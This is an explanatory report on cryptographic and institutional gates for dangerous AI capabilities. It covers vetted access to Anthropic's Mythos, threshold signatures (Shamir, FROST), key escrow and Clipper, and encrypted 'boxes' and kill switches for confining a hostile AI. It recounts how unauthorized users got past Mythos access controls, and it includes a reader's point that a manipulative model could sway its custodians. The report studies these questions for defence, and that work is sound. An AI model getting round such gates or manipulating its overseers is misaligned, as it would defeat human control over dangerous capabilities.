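# Cryptographic and institutional mechanisms for conditionally unlocking dangerous AI capabilities

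## What it means to lock an AI capability behind outside approval

Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in 2026 to look for security flaws in its own products. The model found weaknesses that could have given hackers undetected access to patient data, as Hook reported in *Epic Turns To AI To Patch Security Flaws In Health Records System* (2026), and Epic paused some product development to patch them. A criminal seeking the same records would want the model for nearly the same task, up to the point where the defender writes a patch.

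Health organisations worried about that criminal from the start. Mythos lets people without expertise carry out complex attacks on their own, according to *Claude Mythos and its Health Sector Implications* (2026), a bulletin from Health-ISAC, the body through which the sector shares warnings of cyberattacks. Anthropic had kept the model from the general public. Fierce Healthcare's *More tidbits from Epic UGM* confirms that Epic took part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for firms that look after critical software. Glasswing is an example of vetted access, in which a developer gives a restricted model only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

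A gate, here, is any arrangement that keeps a capability unavailable until a stated approval arrives from someone the user does not control. Vetted access is one kind of gate. Others divide a key among several people, make a chip stop working without a licence, or build the lock into the model itself.

The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, as Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*. Letting the model judge each request on its merits would be simpler than requiring outside approval, but a filter that sees only the text will turn away some honest researchers and let some attackers through, whatever threshold the developer sets. Users can describe themselves in the text, but an attacker can lie about this. Wybitul proposes using facts that are harder to fake, such as a confirmed position at a research institution.

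### The five parts of a gate

A gate, whether cryptographic or institutional, has something to protect, a key or permission that opens it, an authoriser who grants that key or permission, an enforcement point that checks for it, and some record of use.

A lock can protect a model's weights, part of its behaviour, or the computing power it runs on. Weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that are set by training. Together with a fairly short program they make up the model, and they fit in a file. Most people never handle that file and instead use the model through a service, sending text to the developer's computers and getting text back. The developer can read each request, refuse it, log it, and close the user's account. Someone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines, retrain it, and remove any check that came with it, and the developer cannot take the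 file back.

A gate on behaviour blocks certain requests but leaves the model in general use. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class, it diverted some high-risk questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. A gate on computing power restricts the hardware. For instance, a chip licence is a signed permission that expires, and without a valid one an AI chip stops or limits its work, whatever model is loaded onto it.

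A key or a permission opens the gate, and most computer permissions also depend on keys, so some cryptography is needed here. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long random number, can restore it. A 256-bit key has 2^256 possible values, roughly 10^77, so if the cipher is sound, nobody will find the key by trying them all. In the simplest arrangement, the same key encrypts and decrypts the data. Public-key cryptography instead uses a pair of keys, a public key that anyone may see and a private key that its owner keeps secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it.

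Key pairs also make digital signatures possible. The owner of a private key *sk* computes a short string *s* = Sign(*sk*, *m*) from a message *m*. Anyone with the matching public key *pk* can then run Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if that private key produced *s* for that exact message. An approval can therefore be a signed message, such as "this hospital may use this model until Friday", which a machine anywhere can check without contacting anyone. The signature proves which key signed the message, but not that the signer told the truth or signed freely.

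The authoriser is the person or body whose approval the gate requires, and a keyholder holds all or part of the key needed to give that approval. They may be different people, as when a committee decides and a technician has the key. For Mythos, the authoriser is Anthropic. Axios reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* describes how the company later merged its programmes into three access tiers. Wybitul would split the authoriser's job by making the rules for each field of knowledge public and having third parties that already run identity checks confirm a user's affiliation.

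The enforcement point is the software, chip or service that checks for approval and blocks the capability without it. Wybitul sketches one for advanced virology. The model begins to answer, a classifier detects that the answer draws on the restricted field, and a separate mechanism checks the user's credentials and stops the model if the required one is missing. The framework is conceptual, but it shows that such an enforcement point must identify both who the user is and whether the request requires approval.

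The last component is a record of use. In Wybitul's scheme, a verified user works without interruption while the system logs the use in the background for auditors. A log is useful only if someone reads it and acts on it, since it blocks nothing by itself. It matters most when the person who unlocked the capability was authorized to do so.

### Withheld information and withheld permission

Some gates withhold information that the capability needs. A machine that stores encrypted weights does not hold a working model until it has the key, so there is no check to bypass. With other gates, everything the capability needs is already in place and only permission is missing. A program looks for an approval and stops if it finds none.

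Encryption can withhold information even from people with an undisputed right to it. The International Association for Cryptologic Research, a scholarly society of cryptographers, demonstrated this by accident in its 2025 online election. Three trustees each held part of the key needed to decrypt the result, and one of them lost his part. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the association could neither obtain nor verify the outcome and had to run the election again.

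People can get access to a locked capability without permission even when the approval procedure works as designed. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it gave access to a group of about 40 companies. A handful of people in a private online forum were using the model the same day, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group pieced together the rest of what it needed from information that had leaked earlier, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026). The story rests on one unnamed person and documents that Bloomberg saw; Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. If the account is right, the group got access without any authoriser's approval. They still had it when the story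 came out, which suggests that any record of their access had not yet led anyone to cut them off.

A permission gate is only as strong as its enforcement point. Even an approval that nobody can forge is no help if there is another way to reach the model that bypasses the check. Much therefore depends on who controls the machine that does the checking. If it belongs to the developer, users cannot alter it, though some of the developer's staff and contractors perhaps can. If the check runs on the user's own computer, alongside the weights, the computer's owner can in principle remove it, so the gate depends on the owner's cooperation.

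Withholding information has a different weakness, because it works only until the information is first unlocked. To run a model, a computer has to decrypt the weights, and anyone able to read the computer's memory at that moment can copy them. Anthropic can withdraw a permission before the next request arrives, but nobody can withdraw a file that someone else has copied. The two methods therefore work well together. A developer can encrypt the weights and release the key only to a machine whose operator cannot read or change what happens inside it. Key escrow, in which third parties hold a copy of a key and release it under stated conditions, also combines the two methods, since encryption keeps the information unreadable until people grant permission.

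### Insider abuse, coercion and capture

Stronger cryptography does little to prevent failures by the people who control approval. They can misuse that control, give in to pressure, or lose it to someone else.

Insider abuse is misuse of the gate by someone who legitimately holds part of the power to open it. The contractor in the Mythos affair is close to a pure case, because one person's legitimate access helped to let in others who had none. According to Bloomberg, the group had not used the model for cyberattacks. David Lindner, the security chief of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access across the 40 companies and that a leak "was bound to happen". To take invented numbers, suppose 2,000 people have access and each, independently, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on. The probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999^2000,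 or about 86 per cent. Careful vetting of each person may therefore not be enough when the list is long.

Coercion means forcing authorisers to open or close the gate by law, threat or economic pressure. In February 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until a Friday evening to grant the military unfettered access to its model. If it refused, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026), the Pentagon would either cut ties and declare the company a "supply chain risk" or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it adapt the model to military needs. Anthropic refused, citing mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and the government applied the label. A federal judge in California later found that the Pentagon had acted illegally, but in September an appeals court in Washington, ruling on a parallel designation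 under a different rule, sided with the Pentagon by two votes to one (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Governments can also press a company to restrict access. About two months after the ultimatum, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to extend Mythos to 120 companies, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The government therefore wanted Anthropic to loosen one restriction while keeping another tight. The report mentions no legal order, and by the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic had extended access to more than 200 companies and governments.

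Capture means gaining control over who the authorisers are or the rules they follow, so it outlasts any single decision. This has happened among certificate authorities, the companies that sign statements tying a public key to a website. Browsers rely on those signatures when deciding whether to trust the site. In 2016 Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, found that one authority, WoSign, had bought full ownership of another, StartCom, without making the disclosure that Mozilla's policy required. Both companies denied it until the evidence was too strong, according to Mozilla's *Distrusting New WoSign and StartCom Certificates* (2016). The two were no longer independent authorities, but no signature check could have revealed this, because a key works the same under a new owner.

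WoSign had also put false dates on certificates with genuine signatures to get around a deadline for retiring an old signing method. Mozilla responded by refusing certificates from either company dated after 21 October 2016. This remedy depended on dates the companies themselves wrote, so Mozilla warned that if it discovered any more backdating, it would immediately and permanently stop trusting both companies.

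### Theft and lockout

Gates can also fail through ordinary theft, when outsiders steal the model weights or a key used to sign approvals. A thief with the weights has the model permanently, whereas a thief with a signing key can issue valid-looking approvals only until someone notices and the enforcement point stops accepting that key. Stealing less sensitive information can also help outsiders get past a gate. The Mythos group, for example, relied partly on information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training startup.

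Lockout happens when a gate fails to open for a legitimate request because keys or approvers are missing. The cryptographers' election is an example. Its rules required all three trustees to decrypt the votes, which stopped any two from doing so on their own but also meant that one lost key could ruin the election. For the rerun, the association required any two of the three. This protects against the loss of one key but weakens protection against insiders, because two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third.

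### Failing closed and failing open

Every gate will sometimes be unable to reach a decision because an approver is unreachable, a server is down or a classifier's result is uncertain. The capability then stays locked if the gate fails closed and available if it fails open. A single system can do both. Wybitul proposes refusing an unverified user when the classifier has high confidence that the answer belongs to a restricted field, but letting the model continue in borderline cases, with extra logging and a later review. In those borderline cases, the reviewer may discover harm only after it has happened.

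Failing closed hurts the people the gate was supposed to serve. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company had set Fable 5's blocks conservatively at launch and that they would stop some legitimate security work. An authoriser can also exclude people by overlooking them. Early in Project Glasswing, Sha Edathumparampil, the technology chief of a Florida hospital group, complained that healthcare seemed to be missing from the partner list (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health systems push to be ‘at the table’ on Anthropic’s Mythos*). Hospitals are badly placed to wait because they run on thin margins and old software. The computer scientist Rahul Gomes told Hook that they cannot switch a system off for an hour to update it the way a bank might.

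Failing open hurts people who never asked for the capability and have no say in the gate. Christopher Rowland, who covered the Epic case for the New York Times, imagined an intruder erasing penicillin allergies from thousands of records. Mythos had not established that records could be altered, so this harm is hypothetical. But the flaws it found would have let someone in undetected, and patients cannot complain about a breach nobody has noticed, whereas a security firm that Anthropic turns away can complain immediately. An authoriser who relies on complaints will therefore probably hear too much about wrongful refusals and too little about wrongful approvals.

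The downside of a closed gate also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. Google says its Gemini 4 Argon model found a critical flaw in hospital software used around the world (Bruce, 2026, *Google says new Gemini model found critical flaw in hospital software*). Scott Dresen, the security chief of the Michigan hospital group Corewell Health, told Becker's Hospital Review that his organisation plans on the assumption that such capabilities will become broadly accessible. If he is right, a gate on one company's model gives defenders time to patch, but defenders without access to the model benefit much less from that time.

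## Dividing a key among several holders

Secret sharing splits a key into *n* shares so that any *t* of them rebuild it, while fewer than *t* reveal nothing about it. A developer who instead keeps the key to a dangerous capability in one place has to trust whoever looks after that place. Giving copies to five people guards against loss but makes theft easier, because any of the five can then unlock the capability alone. If the key is cut into five pieces, losing one makes the rest useless, and a thief with four pieces of a 256-bit key has only about 51 bits left to guess, few enough for a handful of graphics cards to search.

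### Shamir's method with small numbers

In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method for dividing a key. It relies on the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. A dealer, the person or machine that makes the shares, picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 3*x*, whose height at *x* = 0 is the secret. Holder 1 receives *f*(1) = 10, holder 2 receives *f*(2) = 13 and holder 3 receives *f*(3) = 16. The arithmetic is modulo 17, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 17, and 20 would become 3. These three shares are already below 17 and don't change, but taking remainders matters for secrecy.

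When holders 1 and 2 pool their shares, they find that the line rises from 10 to 13 in one step. The slope is therefore 3, and one step back from 10 gives 7. Holders 1 and 3 find a rise of 6 over two steps and reach the same answer. A computer does this with a weighted sum. For holders 1 and 2, the weights are 2 and −1, and 2×10 − 1×13 = 7. For holders 1 and 3, the weights are 3/2 and −1/2, which are equivalent to 10 and 8 modulo 17. The sum is then 10×10 + 8×16 = 228, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 17. The weights depend only on which holders take part, so anyone can calculate them without seeing a share.

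Without the other shares, holder 1 knows only that the line passes through 10 at *x* = 1. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 10. If the secret were 12, the slope would be 15, because 12 + 15 = 27, which leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible secrets fits exactly one slope, and the dealer chose among all 17 slopes at random, so seeing the share does not change how likely each secret is, and a faster computer would not help. With ordinary whole numbers and upward slopes, holder 1 would know that the secret was below 10. The dealer must also allow a slope of zero, because otherwise holder 1 could rule out 10 as the secret.

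For higher thresholds, the dealer replaces the line with a curve. Three points determine a parabola, and in general *t* points determine a polynomial of degree *t* − 1. Real systems replace 17 with a prime of around 256 bits.

### Signing without assembling the key

To use a key split with Shamir's method, the holders have to combine their shares, which puts the whole key in one machine's memory. Anyone who controls that machine can copy the key and use it from then on without the other holders. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, describe any single party with access to a key as a point of failure for secrecy, correctness and availability.

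Any *t* of *n* keyholders can produce a threshold signature together without ever putting the key in one place. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies one widely studied way to do this.

FROST produces Schnorr signatures, which are easiest to understand by starting with a single signer. They use a group, which is a set of mathematical elements that can be added together, and a fixed public element of it, *B*. Multiplying *B* by a secret number *s* is easy, but if the numbers are large, no known method on today's computers can recover *s* from the result. So *s* is the private key and *PK* = *s*·*B* is the public key. To sign a message, the owner picks a new random number *k*, called a nonce, and computes *R* = *k*·*B*. A hash function, which turns any input into a number that nobody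 can predict or steer, then computes a challenge *c* from *R*, *PK* and the message. The signature is *R* together with *z* = *k* + *c*·*s*. Anyone can check that *z*·*B* equals *R* + *c*·*PK*, and the random *k* keeps *s* hidden.

Before anyone can sign with FROST, each signer *i* needs a Shamir share *s*ᵢ = *f*(*i*) of the key. Connolly and colleagues leave open how signers get their shares. A trusted dealer can make them, but then one machine holds the whole key at the start, which is one reason organisations hold supervised key ceremonies. Alternatively, the signers can run distributed key generation. They each pick a random number, split it among the whole group, and add up the shares received from everyone to get their own share of the key. The key is the sum of the random numbers, and no one ever learns it.

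In round one, each participating signer picks two secret nonces, *d*ᵢ and *e*ᵢ, and sends the elements *D*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ·*B* and *E*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ·*B* to a coordinator. The coordinator does not need a share of the key.

In round two, the coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of these elements. Each signer hashes them into a personal factor *ρ*ᵢ, adds up all the *D*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ·*E*ᵢ to get *R*, and computes the challenge *c* as a lone signer would. The signer then returns

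*z*ᵢ = *d*ᵢ + *ρ*ᵢ·*e*ᵢ + *λ*ᵢ·*s*ᵢ·*c*

where *λ*ᵢ is the weight from Shamir's reconstruction. The factor *ρ*ᵢ ties the nonces to this message and this set of signers, which blocks a forgery attack on earlier schemes. Signers must delete their nonces afterwards and never use them again.

The coordinator adds up the *z*ᵢ. The nonce parts sum to one combined nonce *k*, and the weighted shares sum to *s*, so the total is *k* + *c*·*s*, an ordinary Schnorr signature.

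In the example with small numbers, holders 1 and 2 have shares 10 and 13 and weights 2 and −1. Suppose the challenge is 5 and their nonce parts are 4 and 6. Holder 1 returns 4 + 2×10×5 = 104, which is 2 modulo 17, and holder 2 returns 6 − 13×5 = −59, which is 9 modulo 17. The sum is 11, and nobody calculated the key, 7, to produce it. Someone who knew the key and used the combined nonce, 10, would get the same result, because 10 + 5×7 = 45, which is also 11 modulo 17.

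This is convenient for a gate because the enforcement point needs no information about the committee. Two versions of FROST produce signatures that existing software for the common Ed25519 and Ed448 schemes can verify without modification. However, the finished signature does not show which holders approved, so that must be recorded separately.

A run of FROST also fails if any signer chosen for it refuses to take part or returns an invalid number. The coordinator can identify whoever sent an invalid number and start again with other signers, if enough remain.

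Threshold methods work for decryption too, so several people could jointly decrypt model weights without assembling the key. That protects the key but not the weights, which end up decrypted on whatever machine runs the model.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has not yet standardised any of these schemes. In a January 2026 call written by Brandão and Peralta, it asked researchers to submit threshold versions of signing, encryption, decryption and key generation, along with related tools, and it plans to use the material to inform later recommendations. By November 2026 it had gathered 60 preview write-ups in three rounds, including one on FROST. The full submissions, with open-source code and measurements, were still to come, and NIST had not confirmed a deadline.

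### Theft against lockout

The number of holders who must agree, *t* out of *n*, affects the risk that a thief can gather enough shares to rebuild the key. If a thief obtains each holder's share with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of obtaining at least *t* shares is the sum, over every *k* from *t* to *n*, of C(*n*, *k*) · *p*^*k* · (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* holders from *n*.

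With *p* at 5 per cent, the probability that exactly three shares in a 3-of-5 scheme are stolen is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.113 per cent. Including four or five thefts brings the total chance of compromise to about 0.12 per cent. The same formula gives the chance of lockout, which happens when at least *n* − *t* + 1 holders in a *t*-of-*n* scheme are unavailable. For 3-of-5 that is again three people, so if each is unavailable 5 per cent of the time, the chance of lockout is also about 0.12 per cent.

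| Scheme | Chance of theft | Chance of lockout |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.01% | 14% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4-of-5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5-of-5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring every holder to agree protects best against theft, but a 5-of-5 scheme could not be unlocked almost one time in four. Adding holders while keeping the threshold at a bare majority reduces the risks of both theft and lockout, to about 0.02 per cent each for a 4-of-7 scheme. These figures depend on holders failing independently, which is doubtful for colleagues who share an employer or a software supplier.

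The 5 per cent also has to refer to a period of time, because a gate may be in use for years and a thief could collect one share this year and another the next. Holders can counter this by refreshing their shares. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) includes this technique in a design for guarding cryptocurrency. In the small example, the holders could add the line 5*x*, which is zero at *x* = 0. The shares 10, 13 and 16 become 15, 6 and 14, and the secret is still 7. A thief who combines holder 1's old share, 10, with holder 2's new one, 6, gets 14 instead of 7. In practice, every holder contributes a random line so that nobody knows the total change. Refreshing does not stop a thief who already has enough shares from the same period.

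### A lost share and a false screen

The cryptographers' election of 2025 used a 3-of-3 scheme and failed as the table suggests it might: one trustee lost a key, and the other two could not decrypt the result without it. IACR (2025), the association that held the election, called the loss an honest mistake. Members could see on the election's public page that two trustees had submitted their part of the decryption and the third had not, but nobody could do anything about it. The association scheduled the rerun for 21 November to 20 December and promised to adopt the new 2-of-3 rule and give trustees a written procedure.

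At the 5 per cent rates used above, that change cuts the chance of lockout by a factor of about 20 and raises the chance that enough trustees are corrupt by a factor of 58. It still seems right for a scholarly society, whose trustees are more likely to mislay a key than to conspire. The association could also ask its members to vote again, whereas an organisation that encrypted its only copy of something and lost the key could not recover it.

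On 21 February 2025, Bybit, a large cryptocurrency exchange, had enough keyholders available, and they all approved a transaction that gave thieves about $1.5 billion. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to the North Korean state.

The money was in a wallet that required at least three people to sign. The wallet counted separate signatures instead of combining shares, but the rule had the same purpose as a threshold signature. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025) report in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* that the signers saw what appeared to be a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. Bybit (2025) said that the attackers had first compromised a developer's credentials at Safe, which supplied the wallet software, and that investigators had found no intrusion into Bybit's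 own systems.

According to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*, the signers approved the transaction without verifying its full details on the hardware device that held the key. Rivas and colleagues also fault them for this, but add that the details were not in an easily readable form and that designers should expect signers to approve blindly. They suggest that an internal service checking each transaction against preset rules might have stopped the theft.

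Every signature was valid, so the wallet opened as its rule required. A higher threshold would have helped only if one of the extra signers had looked at something other than the same false screen. A threshold signature proves that *t* keyholders, or people with their shares, approved one exact string of data. People and procedures outside the protocol have to determine whether the string matches what the signers thought they were approving, and whether approving it was wise. Connolly and colleagues likewise leave it to each application to check what its signers sign.

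Keyholders will probably find it harder to check a request to unlock an AI capability than a request to transfer money. A transfer has an amount and a recipient, and a simple rule can compare both with a list. A request to look for flaws in a hospital's record system is acceptable only if the requester works for the hospital, the system belongs to the hospital, and the findings go to the people who will fix them. The keyholders have to establish all of that before they sign.

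### Signed requests to a model

Some proposals try to build part of the judgement into the cryptography. *Policy-based Access to Powerful Models* is a project proposal that Pratyush Ranjan Tiwari, a doctoral candidate at Johns Hopkins University, wrote shortly after the UK AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It uses policy-based signatures, which let a user sign only messages that satisfy a rule *P* set by some authority. The model runs on isolated hardware, and each query *q* must arrive with a signature from the user's key. The user can produce that signature only if *P*(*q*) = 1, so getting a forbidden query through would require breaking the cryptography.

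A developer could apply the same rule with an ordinary check on its own servers. Tiwari concedes that this would be enough if everyone with access to those servers were trustworthy. The signatures guard against an employee who might switch the check off. They also leave a record for auditors. An authority could give a research laboratory a key with a looser rule than other users have, and could hide parts of the rule from the developer.

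The policy *P* is the weak point, because someone has to write it as a program that answers yes or no for any query. Tiwari names the limited range of workable policies as the project's main risk. It is easy to write a rule such as "no query longer than a page", but writing "no query that would help an attacker more than a defender" as a program would require solving the original problem. Giving users separate keys helps, because access can then depend on facts about the user that aren't in the query. But someone still has to decide who receives which key, and the proposal does not divide that decision among several people.

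### Models that run while encrypted

A more ambitious idea is to keep the model encrypted even while it runs, which fully homomorphic encryption makes possible in principle. It lets a computer without the key take two encrypted numbers and produce the encrypted form of their sum or product. A neural network consists largely of additions and multiplications, so the computer can run the whole network this way and get an encrypted answer that it cannot read.

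Paul Christiano's *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (2010) proposed using this to confine a hostile superintelligence. The AI would work inside the encryption to design a safe successor, and only a successor that passed an automatic test could send a message out. Christiano assumed, "optimistically" in his word, that researchers already had a way to verify that an AI was friendly. Andrew Trask made the idea more concrete in a 2017 tutorial by training a small neural network with encrypted weights. A person with the secret key could unlock the whole network or only single predictions.

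*An AGI kill switch with defined security properties*, a later forum post, adds a divided key. At least *m* of *n* custodians would have to take part before readable text could go into the model or come out of it. Indistinguishability obfuscation would hide the workings of the program that combines their shares, so that the whole key never appeared anywhere. If the custodians saw signs of bad behaviour while monitoring the model, they would destroy enough shares to make a quorum impossible, deliberately causing the kind of lockout that the IACR suffered by accident.

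One reader of the post objected that a physical off switch for the server room, with keys held by several people, would do nearly the same job. Another pointed out that custodians have to read the decrypted output to judge it, so a manipulative model could influence them directly. The author agreed that people are the weakest part of the scheme and claimed only a marginal improvement over a physical switch. That claim is strongest for theft, because a thief who copies the encrypted weights cannot use them, whereas an off switch has no effect on a stolen copy.

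The computational overhead is the larger obstacle. The post calls it extremely high and enough to make the system uncompetitive, but gives no figure. A language model does roughly two arithmetic operations per weight for each word or part of a word it writes, so a model with 100 billion weights needs about 200 billion operations. Under homomorphic encryption, each operation acts on encrypted data much larger than the number it encodes. If that made the whole computation 10,000 times slower, an invented but plausible figure, a ten-second reply would take about 28 hours. Every query and reply would also have to wait for the custodians.

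An encrypted model with a divided key is still a research idea that developers could not yet offer to customers, though researchers are working on its components. Five of the 60 write-ups that NIST gathered concern fully homomorphic encryption, and most of those five involve a divided key. Brandão and Peralta's example of a use is running AES, an ordinary cipher, under homomorphic encryption, which takes far less computation than running a language model. *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy*, which takes up Christiano's idea, is a plan by someone who had begun learning the necessary mathematics and programming four months earlier.

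### Replacing an ageing signature algorithm

A gate may have to outlast its original signature scheme. FROST depends on nobody being able to compute *s* from *s*·*B*, and a large enough quantum computer could do that. Dividing the key would not help, because the attacker could compute the whole key from the public key without needing anything from the holders. Porechna notes that a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important federal systems to adopt quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031.

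*The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) distinguishes two steps in changing the signature algorithm. The enforcement point has to be updated to check the new signatures, and the keyholders need a way to produce them together. The second step can be much harder when the key is divided.

NIST has standardised two main replacements. ML-DSA relies on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and SLH-DSA relies only on hash functions. Threshold versions of ML-DSA exist as research. *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026) presents one whose signatures can be checked with unmodified ML-DSA software. SLH-DSA is far less suitable for threshold signing. FROST works because the holders' contributions can be added together, but adding the hashes of several shares does not give the hash of the secret.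 The holders would have to compute the hash jointly on hidden data, which Porechna considers too computationally demanding to be practical.

Porechna, of EternaX Labs, avoids the problem by never dividing the signature key. Each member signs with their own ordinary key, under any signature scheme, and a separate number, called the seal, shows that enough members took part. At setup the members jointly create two secret numbers, *k*₁ and *k*₂, which they hold only as Shamir shares. A hash turns the requested operation into a number *x*, and the seal is *k*₁·*x* + *k*₂. Each member computes this formula on their own shares, and the weighted sum described earlier combines any *t* results into the seal. The enforcement point checks the members' signatures, compares their shares with commitments recorded at setup, rebuilds the seal, and confirms that nobody has used this *k*₁ and *k*₂ before.

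Changing the signature algorithm then requires each member to register a new public key and retire the old one. Members can switch one at a time, although an approval that includes even one old key is only as strong as that key. The seal needs no replacement, because a quantum computer is no better than any other at finding a secret from too few shares. The seal also adds protection against ordinary theft. Someone who steals *t* signing keys but none of the shares cannot approve a new operation, as long as the affected members have not already released their shares for that pair of numbers.

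Each pair of secret numbers in this design works only once, so members have to prepare a stock in advance, and approvals stop if it runs out. For 20 members and 10,000 operations, each member sends only about 12 megabytes. Porechna leaves open how to refresh the shares without interrupting approvals, and the demonstration software still uses older, quantum-vulnerable algorithms as stand-ins. Bribing or coercing *t* members also defeats the design, as it would any threshold scheme.

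The enforcement point must also be able to run the new checks. If it accepts only an old-style signature, Porechna's fallback is a tamper-resistant device that holds a complete master key and uses it after the members approve. That again creates a single place where someone could steal the whole key. The fallback also keeps the old signature in use, so a chip that can never be updated to check the new kind would remain open to the quantum attack even if its keyholders had upgraded.

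## Key escrow: the Clipper chip and the arguments since

In April 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones. Anyone could buy a phone device with strong encryption, and two government agencies would each keep half of the key needed to decrypt its calls. Few people ever used the chip, but it began a dispute over key escrow that has lasted more than thirty years.

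The plan was a response to a device AT&T announced in 1992, which plugged into an ordinary telephone and encrypted its calls. Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that officials feared criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, hurriedly designed a replacement that gave police a way to decrypt calls. AT&T recalled the original model, and the government agreed to buy many of the new ones.

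### How Clipper worked

Denning and Smid's *Key Escrowing Today* (September 1994) is the fullest public account of the system. Miles Smid managed the escrow programme at NIST and Dorothy Denning had reviewed the secret technology for the government, so they were not neutral. The paper lists the safeguards at length but explicitly does not assess how well they work.

Each chip held a serial number, a unique 80-bit unit key, and a family key that all the chips shared. Its cipher, Skipjack, was secret, partly so that nobody could build a compatible device without the escrow feature.

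Technicians programmed the chips in a secure room with an officer from each of the two escrow agencies present. If one officer needed to step out, everybody had to leave. A workstation generated each unit key and split it using exclusive-or, which compares two strings of bits and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. To split the key 1011, for instance, the workstation could pick a random string, 0110, and combine it with the key to get 1101. One agency would receive 0110 and the other 1101. Combining those gives 1011 again, but each half alone is a random string that reveals nothing about the key. This is a form of secret sharing in which both holders must take part to recover the key.

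One half of each chip's key went to NIST and the other to a division of the Treasury. Before the halves left the room, the workstation encrypted them with another key that both agencies had contributed to, so neither agency could read even its own half. To guard against lockout, officers made four copies of each half and kept two at a backup site. Every safe needed two people to open it.

When two Clipper users started a private call, their devices agreed on a new session key, *KS*, for that call alone. Each chip then produced a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Writing *E*(*K*, *m*) for the message *m* encrypted under the key *K*, the field was

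*E*(family key, [*E*(unit key, *KS*), serial number, checksum])

The field contained an 80-bit encrypted session key, a 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum for detecting tampering. The device sent it at the start of the call. The chip at the other end would not decrypt anything until it received a field that passed its check, so the chip in the user's device enforced the government's access.

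An investigator who wanted to listen had to go through several steps:

1. The investigator took a court order to the telephone company, which sent a copy of the target's calls to a monitoring site.
2. If the calls appeared to be encrypted, the investigator passed them through a special computer that held the family key. It opened the access field and displayed the chip's serial number.
3. The investigator sent both agencies a certificate that gave the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration, the chip's serial number and the serial number of the special computer. A government lawyer had to confirm that the wiretap was lawful.
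4. Two officers from each agency took the disks out of their safes, copied the relevant half and carried it to the monitoring site by hand.
5. The officers checked that they had the right computer, loaded both halves and typed in the date on which the surveillance had to end. The computer rebuilt the unit key and used it to recover the session key of each call.
6. By that date, the investigator had to erase the unit key. The agencies expected confirmation, and if none arrived they would alert the Department of Justice.

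The court therefore gave the authorisation, and the agencies only held the two halves of the key. The rules required each agency to release its half when it received a proper certificate, without judging the case. Both agencies also belonged to the executive branch, so a president who wanted the two halves would have needed to pressure only subordinates.

A unit key also gave access to far more than one wiretap required, because it worked on both sides of every call the chip had ever made or would make. Only erasing the key in the last step limited its use to the period of the court order.

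Denning and Smid described an interim system. In the final version, computers would hold the key halves and send them electronically, which would have eliminated most of the hand-carrying and double-locked safes. The aim was to let an investigator decrypt calls within two hours of presenting a valid certificate.

### Blaze's finding and the end of Clipper

The NSA lent Blaze a sample of a related encryption card and agreed that he could publish what he found. He examined how the chip stopped people from using the cipher without sending a usable access field, and found the safeguard weak. A modified device could send a field that the receiving chip would accept but investigators could not use, so its user could keep the strong encryption and avoid the escrow. Blaze circulated a paper in April 1994, and the New York Times soon ran the story on its front page.

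The government replied on 2 June in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It correctly pointed out that nothing in the paper let anyone decrypt another person's calls. The method was also too slow for live telephone conversations, though Denning and Smid accepted that it might work for e-mail. They said that production cards would lock up after too many bad fields. According to NIST, officials had known that a determined user could defeat the feature, and such a user would more likely buy a device without escrow.

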